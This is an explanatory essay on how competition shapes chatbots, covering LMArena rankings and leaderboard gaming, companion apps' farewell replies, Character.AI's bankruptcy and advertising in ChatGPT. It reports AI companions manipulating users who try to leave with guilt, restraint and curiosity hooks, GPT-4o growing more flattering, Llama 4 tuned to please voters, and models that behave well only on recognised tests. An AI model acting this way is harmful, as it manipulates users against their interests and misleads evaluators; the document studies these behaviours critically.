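Developers compete directly for approval on LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has counted more than 3 million votes on over 400 models. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps people from voting for a brand, and because visitors ask whatever they like, developers cannot prepare their models for a fixed list of questions.

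LMArena converts these votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, the same formula that reward models use, but on a different scale. If two models have ratings A and B, the predicted chance that the first beats the second is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Suppose model X wins 640 of its 1,000 contests with model Y. Its odds of winning are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives X a lead of 100 points. If Y leads Z by another 100 points, X should lead Z by 200 and beat it about 76% of the time, even if users have never compared the two directly. The leaderboard uses the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together, so a model gains more by beating strong opponents than weak ones.

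The votes behind the rating can be unreliable, because a visitor can see at once that an answer is clear and well laid out but has to do some work to find out that it is wrong. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled training data, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer with invented details about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI's count needs independent confirmation, since its business depends on paid experts being better judges than unpaid visitors, but OpenAI encountered the same weakness when it trained on users' quick choices.

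A leaderboard can correct for some of this with *style control*, which uses all the votes to estimate how much long answers, headings, bold text and lists help a model win, and then subtracts that advantage. In the example, suppose X writes longer answers with more lists than Y, and such answers earn 60 extra points on average, whichever model writes them. X's lead then falls from 100 points to 40, so it would beat Y only about 56% of the time if their answers looked alike.

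Style control reduces the reward for padding, but it can also lower the score of a model whose lists make its answers easier to use. It adjusts only for features a computer can count, such as length and lists, so a model still benefits from any votes it wins with compliments or confident fabrications, which need not make an answer longer.

### Private testing and Llama 4

In April 2025, researchers accused LMArena of letting large companies improve their ratings by testing many models in secret. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 2 million contests between 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to LMArena that visitors saw them too rarely. Others came from universities and research institutes, including Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

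Singh and colleagues found that some companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each performed, and publish only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 such versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Academic laboratories had none, and the researchers suspect that only certain companies knew they could do this.

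A company can raise its score by choosing the best of many, even if the models are identical, because chance affects every rating. If it enters 27 copies of the same model and chance typically moves each rating about 10 points from its true value, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

To test this on the real site, the team secretly entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could explain the gap, as the researchers point out. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. It remains unclear how large an advantage a company gets from having dozens of versions. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

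If LMArena collects enough new votes after a model's release, the part of its rating due to luck should fade. But a company that tries 27 versions also learns what the site's visitors like, and that advantage will remain. Companies can also learn from the votes and requests themselves. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all this data, while the 83 models that anyone can download together received less than 30%.

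To measure how much LMArena data helps, the team trained a model on different mixtures of examples. On a test that closely resembles the site, the model won 23.5% of contests when none of the examples came from LMArena and 49.9% when 70% did. The LMArena data did little to improve the model on other kinds of task, so a developer can climb the ranking without making its model much more useful elsewhere.

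Llama 4 became the best-known example. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version called Maverick for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, this version avoided the question in a long reply full of bullet points, bold text and emojis. Singh and colleagues add that a model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. Meta had an incentive to design one chatbot for voters and another for customers, and customers who chose a model by its rank might not get the version that was ranked.

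LMArena defended its methods in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, explaining that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. Large companies receive more votes under this rule because they often have several of the best models. According to The Decoder, LMArena also said that it tries to meet every developer's request for testing, and disputed that entering several versions automatically brings an advantage. It was considering some of the recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models visitors see.

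It also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison was disappointed by this answer because it leaves out the main objection, that a company can see dozens of scores before choosing which model to release. The rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the company can still pick its luckiest or most crowd-pleasing version.

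### What a ranking leads developers to improve

A leaderboard can start a race when one firm discovers something about users, because every developer sees what wins. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* as a contest in which developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding. Each skill has a weight in the overall score, and each developer tries to raise its weighted win rate without spending too much.

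The benefit of investing in a skill depends on the skill's weight in the ranking, how much improvement the money buys, and how far that improvement raises the chance of winning. Developers may differ in the last two, but they all face the same weights. Suppose a ranking gives pleasant style a weight of 80% and accuracy 20%, and all developers are level on both. Gaining ten rating points in either one raises a developer's chance of winning on it from 50% to 51.4%. That adds about 1.15 percentage points to the overall win rate if the gain is in style, but only 0.29 if it is in accuracy. If both improvements cost the same, every developer will start with style, or with accuracy if the weights are reversed.

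A developer with a large lead in one skill also has less reason to keep improving it. A developer that is 400 points ahead in coding already wins 91% of coding contests, and ten more points would raise that by less than half a percentage point. It gains more by improving a skill in which it is level with its rivals. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers with very different strengths end up with almost the same balance of skills.

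Competition does not always make developers' models alike. If one developer is much better than another at turning money into coding ability, the two can keep specializing. Raman and colleagues studied data from LMArena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, and more of them clustered near the top. But developers kept their own strengths, and customers spread their use across more of them.

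An overall ranking can also hide the needs of smaller groups. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and two platforms that each offer one model. At first, the platforms choose different models and each group uses the one that suits it better, for an average quality of 0.85. When a new model arrives that is good for everyone, both platforms switch to it, and average quality falls to 0.84 because one group has lost the model that served it best. The loss is tiny and the numbers are invented, but the example shows that a popular new model can leave users slightly worse off on average.

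The same rivalry could benefit users if rankings gave weight to qualities that visitors cannot judge from a single answer. Cheng and colleagues' test could be used to publicly score how often each model endorses conduct that most people think is wrong. It would also need to include cases where the person was right, because otherwise a developer could reach the top with a chatbot that condemns everybody. Other rankings could be based on factual accuracy, or on whether people still think the advice was good a month later. The security company Gray Swan already publishes how often different AI agents cheat on tasks.

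Singh and colleagues propose changes that would make such scores harder to manipulate. They want LMArena to publish the result of every version a company tests, limit how many versions a company can test at once (to three, for example), and choose which models to show visitors by a rule that does not favour large companies. They also want LMArena to announce when it removes a model. By their count, it had quietly removed 205, while its official list of removed models had 47.

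Cigarette companies competed to lower their tar figures, but the testing machines understated how much tar smokers inhaled. Test scores would be similarly misleading for a chatbot that behaves well only when it recognizes a test question.

Few people who turn to a chatbot for comfort will consult a leaderboard, but they could still benefit from a better one, just as the tar derby changed cigarettes for smokers who had never read the figures. For that to happen, the leaderboard would have to test the version those people use, which LMArena did not ensure with Llama 4.

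## Companion apps: design that discourages leaving

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI compete for people who want someone to talk to. Character.AI offers millions of characters, many of them written by other users, while Replika gives each person a single companion. *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (Harvard, 2025) cites an estimate by Julian De Freitas, who studies these apps at Harvard Business School, that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

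### Why these apps need people to come back

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts. A programmer pays for a coding assistant to get work done, and comes back when there is more work to do. A companion has no task to finish, so subscribers renew only if they still want to talk to it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that sessions on these apps last as long as those on gaming platforms, but that the apps lose many users in the long run.

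If a fixed share c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber makes 1/c payments, so halving the cancellation rate doubles the revenue from each subscriber. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. At that price, the average subscriber brings in about $50 if 20% cancel each month and about $100 if 10% do.

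Long conversations are expensive to run, and most users pay nothing. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that about 20 million monthly users brought the company only $30 million a year, or $1.50 per user.

Investors have hoped for much more revenue than companion apps now earn. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a consultancy's forecast that the market will reach $141 billion by 2030. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That was more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, but four quarters at that level would bring in $600 million, less than half a percent of the forecast.

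### What the apps reply when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

The team then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of its members independently judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation.

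PolyBuzz did so in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

The replies fell into six types. Some made users feel that they were leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed users for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or implied that they needed permission to leave.

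Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a public good. It had no adverts or paid extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people talking. But how an app earns money does not fully explain the differences. Chai had both adverts and paid extras, yet used these tactics less than half as often as Replika, which had no adverts.

It is also unclear whether the companies intended these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users may have written some of them to be possessive. A language model may have learned clingy farewells from fiction. The companies still decide which characters to promote and can test how those characters respond when someone tries to leave.

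### How well the tactics work and what they cost

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then had to send a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a polite goodbye or one of five lines based on the apps. People could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

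In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these lines in an imaginary conversation and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments with the results from the real apps. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit |
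|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
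| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five lines kept people longer than a polite goodbye did. The study's best-known result, up to 14 times more activity after the farewell, comes from the line hinting at "one more thing". The multiple is so large partly because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost nothing more. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer.

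The hint made people curious, while the other lines tended to make them angry. Anger led people to send extra messages but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after one of the five lines. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely; some did both. One person, whose companion had grabbed their arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

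A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a plain goodbye after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. The hint worked equally well after both, so it did not depend on a long relationship with the app. It raised participants' curiosity but not their enjoyment.

The clingy and threatening lines could drive customers away. In the imaginary conversation, they made people more likely to want to quit, warn others and think that the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although people recognized it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Competition would therefore give a company that tracked cancellations as well as messages reason to drop the threats and pleas that users resent but keep the hint, which held them longest.

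These experiments lasted only minutes. Jessie's users were paid volunteers trying it for the first time, and a hint that works once may irritate people by the fiftieth use. The researchers also did not observe anyone cancelling a subscription.

The apps used "too soon" lines more than twice as often as the hint, although those lines kept people talking for less than half as long. If the companies had deliberately tuned their farewells to prolong conversations, we might expect the hint to be the most common tactic. The pattern suggests that many of the replies came from the characters' personalities or the models' habits, but a company that began testing farewells could quickly find that the hint works better.

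### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

De Freitas, the same two co-authors and a fourth researcher had earlier found that companions can make people feel less lonely. In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each day's conversation, though the average change was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group that had not talked to the companion.

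Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the companion cannot account for the whole decline. The same-day difference between the groups is better evidence that the companion relieved loneliness. In another of the experiments, which Contrary Research summarizes, a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person and better than watching YouTube videos.

OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial also measured dependence. It used ChatGPT, which is not a companion app, and paid each participant $100. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups can show what the voice or topic caused.

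*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Over four weeks, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

Heavier users in the trial were lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT. This was the trial's most widely reported finding, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely during the trial and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for both changes.

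In a later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or, in the comparison group, playing word games. They found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect, and the heaviest users talk to companions for far more than ten minutes a day.

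These results do not support the claim that companion chatbots usually make people lonelier. But a companion could help one person through a bad month and keep another from seeing friends, and such opposite effects could cancel out in an average. None of these trials tested whether an app that pleads with people to stay makes them more dependent than one that lets them leave. Settling that would require randomly assigning users to different farewell messages for months and following up with those who left as well as those who stayed.

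### Character.AI's growth and bankruptcy

Character.AI launched its app in 2022, and it grew quickly. In 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million, valuing the company at $1 billion. The following year, Google rehired Character.AI's founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Futurism. Character.AI then stopped building its own models and adapted ones that anyone can download. By February 2025, it had 20 million monthly users.

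In October 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from talking to its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Regulators were pressing for age checks, and several families had sued over teenagers who killed or harmed themselves.

The company also tried to spend less and earn more from its remaining users. It introduced adverts in mid-2025 and in-app purchases early in 2026. It limited free use and replaced some popular models. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of angry posts about these changes and the new filters and age checks. One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess".

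Those posts are not a representative sample, but the complaints in them were about adverts, worse conversations and restrictions. Users who wanted to leave could look for another app, and some set up forums to find one. Character.AI therefore faced commercial pressure to loosen its restrictions, while lawsuits and regulators pushed it to protect young users.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

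Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and an average of $7 million a month between January and August 2026. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, which would not have covered even the reduced computing bill, let alone salaries and legal fees. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month.

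Legal trouble may also have reduced its revenue. State attorneys general said that minors held 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). If those accounts had earned as much as the others, losing them would have cut revenue by about 10%. Adding that back to the $5.3 million peak gives $5.9 million, still less than the cost of computing. The loss could have been larger if teenagers talked more than adults or lied about their ages, or if the age checks drove adults away.

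Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called legal costs a contributing cause of its failure but said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. A company seeking a buyer may prefer to blame its costs rather than its conduct, but the computing figures support its account. Computing costs probably ended Character.AI's independence, and the courts and regulators made it harder to raise money or grow enough to cover its costs. There is no sign that it failed because users punished it for manipulative farewells.

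Character.AI's staff and technology went to several buyers. Disney had threatened the company in 2025 for using Disney characters without permission. Disney then hired 66 of the company's 86 employees before the sale, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). It also paid $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

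Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app and the Character.AI brand. Its bid was over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Together, the two bids came to about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

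Forty-two attorneys general had tried to block the sale because it included users' private conversations. Character.AI says it will transfer adults' accounts and chat histories to the new owner so that people can keep using them, but will not transfer minors' accounts. The court scheduled hearings on both deals for 7 and 8 December. People attached to a character may find it hard to leave even when a different company takes over their conversations.

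### Companion features at larger firms

Some larger companies have added companions to products that people already use. Snapchat introduced its chatbot, My AI, in February 2023, and users did not have to install a new app to try it. Contrary Research reports that within two months, 150 million people had sent it more than 10 billion messages, or about 67 each.

Meta introduced AI characters to its messaging apps in 2023 and then let users create their own. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. OpenAI announced a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT that October.

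Character.AI and Replika came first, which is consistent with copying. But characters that befriend or flirt with users are an obvious use of a language model, so the dates alone don't show that one company followed another. Offering a companion is also different from making it hard to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested only companion apps, so they did not establish whether Grok or Meta's characters discourage users from leaving.

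Larger companies can also run companions at a loss for longer. Bot Mutiny summarizes Koebler's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money, while Meta and Google can pay for AI with advertising revenue. Character.AI had to limit free conversations because it could not afford them, but a company with other income can let people talk for as long as they like.

Cheaper computing could remove that limit for small companies too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months. That was still only about a third of its average monthly computing bill in 2026. Sacra reports that in January the company halved the cost of generating each piece of text. If costs keep falling and advertisers keep paying as much, free users who talk for hours will become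 profitable, and companion app companies will have more reason to stop them from leaving.

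## Advertising in ChatGPT and the ad-free alternative

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude would stay free of them. The two companies made opposite choices about similar products, but their businesses also differed, which limits what the comparison can show. Most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, while Anthropic had far fewer users and earned its money from business contracts and subscriptions.

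### OpenAI's rules and its case for free access

Tangermann writes in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" about two years before the test. OpenAI postponed its work on advertising during the code red of December 2025, then published its plan on 16 January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI shows the adverts to adults who use ChatGPT for free or on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans have no adverts. Each advert is labelled and appears below the answer. OpenAI shows none to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software classifies as under 18, and it bars adverts near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

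According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI picks adverts by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to earlier adverts. Someone looking for recipes might see an advert for a meal kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an advert, but not who they were or what they had written.

OpenAI's main reason for showing adverts is to widen access. Running a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and the company says that adverts help it offer better free and low-cost versions. Free users can turn the adverts off, but they then get fewer messages a day. For someone who cannot afford a subscription, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT with adverts is therefore a more limited ChatGPT.

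OpenAI also promised that adverts would not influence answers, and said that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Users can see whether an advert is labelled, but not what the answer would have been without advertising. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of the model, and the one that asked more often about budgets and brands led to more clicks on adverts. Choosing that version because of the clicks would break the promise, even if no advertiser had altered any answer. Nobody outside the company could detect this by reading an answer.

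### Anthropic's reasons for refusing adverts

Anthropic explained its decision to keep Claude ad-free in *Claude is a space to think*. Users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, and advertisers will not influence Claude's answers or place products in them.

The company gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with nothing to sell would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits or bedroom conditions. A company that earns money from adverts also has an interest in whether the conversation could end in a sale. The same recommendation can often serve both the user and the advertiser, but when an advertiser can influence the answer, the user may not be able to tell whose interest led to it.

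OpenAI's rules would keep adverts out of this conversation, provided its software recognized sleep as a health topic. But Anthropic also objects to adverts that stay separate from the answers, because they would still give a company reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic says advertising tends to expand once a company has built it into its revenue targets. It also warns that developers do not yet fully understand how models turn goals into behaviour, so the effects of advertising could be unpredictable.

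Anthropic concedes that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions" and that adverts people choose to see might avoid some of these problems. It does not promise to keep Claude ad-free permanently, only to be open about its reasons if it has to revisit the policy. It also wants Claude to make purchases and bookings when users ask. A commission on those sales would bring back some of the temptation in the sleep example, but the announcement does not mention commissions.

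Anthropic gave up less revenue by making the pledge than OpenAI would have, because Anthropic had far fewer free users to show adverts to. The pledge was also good marketing, and Reuters reported that Anthropic bought Super Bowl adverts that month attacking OpenAI for selling ads in ChatGPT. A company that advertises a restriction on itself expects to gain customers by it, as in a race to the top, but for such a race to occur, rivals would also have to copy the restriction.

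### The argument that adverts change the chatbot

The technology columnist Parmy Olson set out the critics' argument before ChatGPT had any adverts. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so a company that sells adverts will design its chatbot to hold that attention. Olson expects designers to make chatbots compliment users more, ask personal questions to prolong conversations, and encourage emotional attachment. She points to what advertising did to social media, and she credits subscriptions with keeping chatbots useful so far.

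Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the Monday the test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* reprints the New York Times essay in which she gave her reasons. She fears that advertisers could manipulate people using what they have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, which they shared partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She does not think adverts are immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

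Hitzig expected OpenAI's first adverts to follow its rules but doubted that later ones would, because the business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and she blamed advertising for gradually eroding both promises.

Advertisers pay for attention when they pay each time somebody sees an advert. But by August 2026 advertisers paid by the click or bid for outcomes such as a purchase in most ChatGPT campaigns, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

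If advertisers pay by the click, OpenAI earns nothing from a man who spends ten hours a week telling ChatGPT about his marriage and never clicks on an advert, but it still has to cover the computing cost. It does earn money from a woman who spends five minutes asking about tents, clicks on an advert and buys a tent. Pay-per-click advertising rewards conversations that end in a purchase, so it creates the danger in Anthropic's sleep example more than the one Olson describes.

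The time people spend using ChatGPT still has some value to OpenAI. A person who uses ChatGPT for everything will eventually use it to shop, and her earlier chats help OpenAI choose an advert. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI was also testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. If advertisers pay for views of these adverts, each extra request could earn money even when nobody clicks.

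Attention had already become a target without adverts. OpenAI was tracking return visits and aiming for 5% more daily users months before it sold any advertising. Hitzig herself suspects that OpenAI was making ChatGPT more flattering to increase daily use. Olson is too generous to subscriptions, because subscribers who cannot bring themselves to cancel pay as much as those the product serves well. Replika had no adverts, yet it was one of the companion apps that pressed users to stay.

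Adverts can let OpenAI earn more from longer conversations, which a fixed fee does not, though for now they bring in little per user. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday. That is about $2.70 for each of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, about as much as adverts earn from 35 of those users.

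The critics have good evidence that the target shapes the model, because GPT-4o became more flattering as OpenAI trained it on users' choices. Keeping advertisers out of the answers does not prevent this, since a chatbot can flatter its users without any influence from advertisers. But GPT-4o came before the adverts, so its behaviour is not evidence that they have made OpenAI do the same again.

Hitzig thinks that "ads or no ads" is the wrong question, because refusing adverts can shut out people who cannot pay. She suggests three other arrangements:

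- Businesses that use AI for work people used to do could pay a surcharge to fund free access, as American telecoms companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- A board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding power over which conversational data OpenAI may use for adverts.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members decide case by case whether to share their health data with researchers.

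A single company would struggle to adopt the surcharge because its business customers could move to a rival without one. The telecoms fund avoids this problem because regulators require carriers to contribute.

### A model of adverts and subscriptions

Anthropic is betting that some people will prefer a chatbot without adverts. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that could lose users by showing adverts. Each time a non-subscriber asks a question, the company decides whether to attach an advert to the answer.

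1. The user reads the answer or turns to an alternative, such as a rival chatbot.
2. If she reads an answer with an advert, the company earns R. If she reads one without, it earns nothing yet, but she builds up good experience of the product.
3. Good experience makes her more likely to stay, while adverts make her more likely to leave for good. Once she has had enough good experience, she subscribes.

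The company shows an advert when R × p ≥ β × Φ, where R is the advertising revenue and p is the chance that the user reads an answer with an advert. Φ is how much more the user is worth to the company in future if this answer has no advert, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to the future. For any given user, the company switches from ad-free answers to adverts once advertising revenue reaches a cutoff. It therefore shows adverts on the questions that advertisers pay most for and to the users who mind adverts least.

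Suppose an advert earns 5 cents if the user reads the answer, and 80% of users do, so it is worth 4 cents on average. If leaving it off would add 3 cents to the user's future value, after weighting by β, the company shows it. In the model, a one-point rise in a rival's appeal cuts the share of users who read the answer from 80% to just under 60%. The advert is then worth 2.98 cents, so the company does better without it.

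Zhang and colleagues conclude that rivals push a company towards ad-free answers, but they assume part of this result. A better rival also draws away people who get ad-free answers, so those answers might build less loyalty and be worth less than 3 cents. If their value fell to 2 cents, the company would go back to showing the advert. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the future advantage of ad-free answers never shrinks as rivals improve.

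The argument also holds only if users notice adverts, dislike them and can easily leave. Leaving is probably not very hard, since most people in Zou's survey had already tried a second assistant. Noticing is a bigger problem, because people who cannot tell that a company was paid to recommend something have no reason to leave over it. Competition can therefore discourage labelled adverts below an answer but do little about hidden ones inside it, where users have to rely on the company's promise.

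In the model, the rival does not choose whether to carry adverts. If the rival added them, it would become less appealing, and the first company could show more adverts before its users left. Competition can therefore lead to more adverts when rivals start selling them, even though it favours ad-free answers when rivals get better.

In a simulation of 500 users over 20 rounds, a company that always showed adverts earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later did not fully make up for this. The simulated users followed the model's equations, so the exercise illustrates the argument without testing it on real people.

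Zhang and colleagues also compare what is best for the company with what is best for the company and its users together. They write that the two can differ only when the company is close to indifferent between its options, but their proof allows "close" to include large differences. With β at 0.95, the value in their simulation, the proof guarantees agreement only if the company's gain from its preferred option is more than 40 times the largest benefit or harm that one answer can bring the user.

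### What had happened by December 2026

Before the holiday season, ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion, double its August rate. EconoTimes cautions that a $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak, because shops advertise heavily around Cyber Monday. ChatGPT was open to advertisers only in the United States in April but in 63 countries by 24 September, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*.

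It is less clear whether the adverts work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor results days before OpenAI announced its first billion. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales from the adverts were three times what it had spent, but companies choose which successes to publicise. Disappointed advertisers would give OpenAI a reason to make the adverts more prominent or to use more of what it knows about people.

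OpenAI has already moved some way in this direction. In January it planned to match adverts to the current conversation, and by February it was also using past chats. By August it offered advertisers tools for tracking purchases and targeting particular groups of customers, and in October it added the adverts that appear during processing. None of this clearly breaks the published rules, so Hitzig's prediction has not come true so far. But the February and August statements did not include OpenAI's January sentence about time spent, though OpenAI said in both that it was following its advertising principles.

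OpenAI says that users have accepted the adverts. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the adverts. In August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong. It published no figures for any of these. Few dismissals may mean that people find the adverts useful or that they ignore them.

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half between October 2025 and September 2026, so the adverts did not cause a mass departure. Growth might have been faster without the adverts, and the totals do not show how many people switched to Claude.

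These figures also do not show whether ChatGPT's answers have changed. OpenAI could randomly withhold adverts from some free users for several months and compare how long the two groups stayed. Because both groups would use the same model, this would measure how people respond to adverts, but not whether advertising had influenced the model's training. To study that, researchers could ask successive versions of ChatGPT the same questions and count how often each one flatters the user, prolongs the conversation or suggests buying something.

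Google has tested adverts in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, and now plans them for Gemini. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes a job listing for an engineering director who would use several messages from a conversation to match people with adverts. Google later made the job title less explicit. According to Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, the company wants to make up for slowing growth in its advertising business.

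Southern (2026) reports in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* that adverts in Google's AI answers cluster around clothing and electronics. This is consistent with the idea that chatbot adverts depend more on what users buy than on how much time they spend, but the count covered only five shopping categories, so it excluded any adverts elsewhere.

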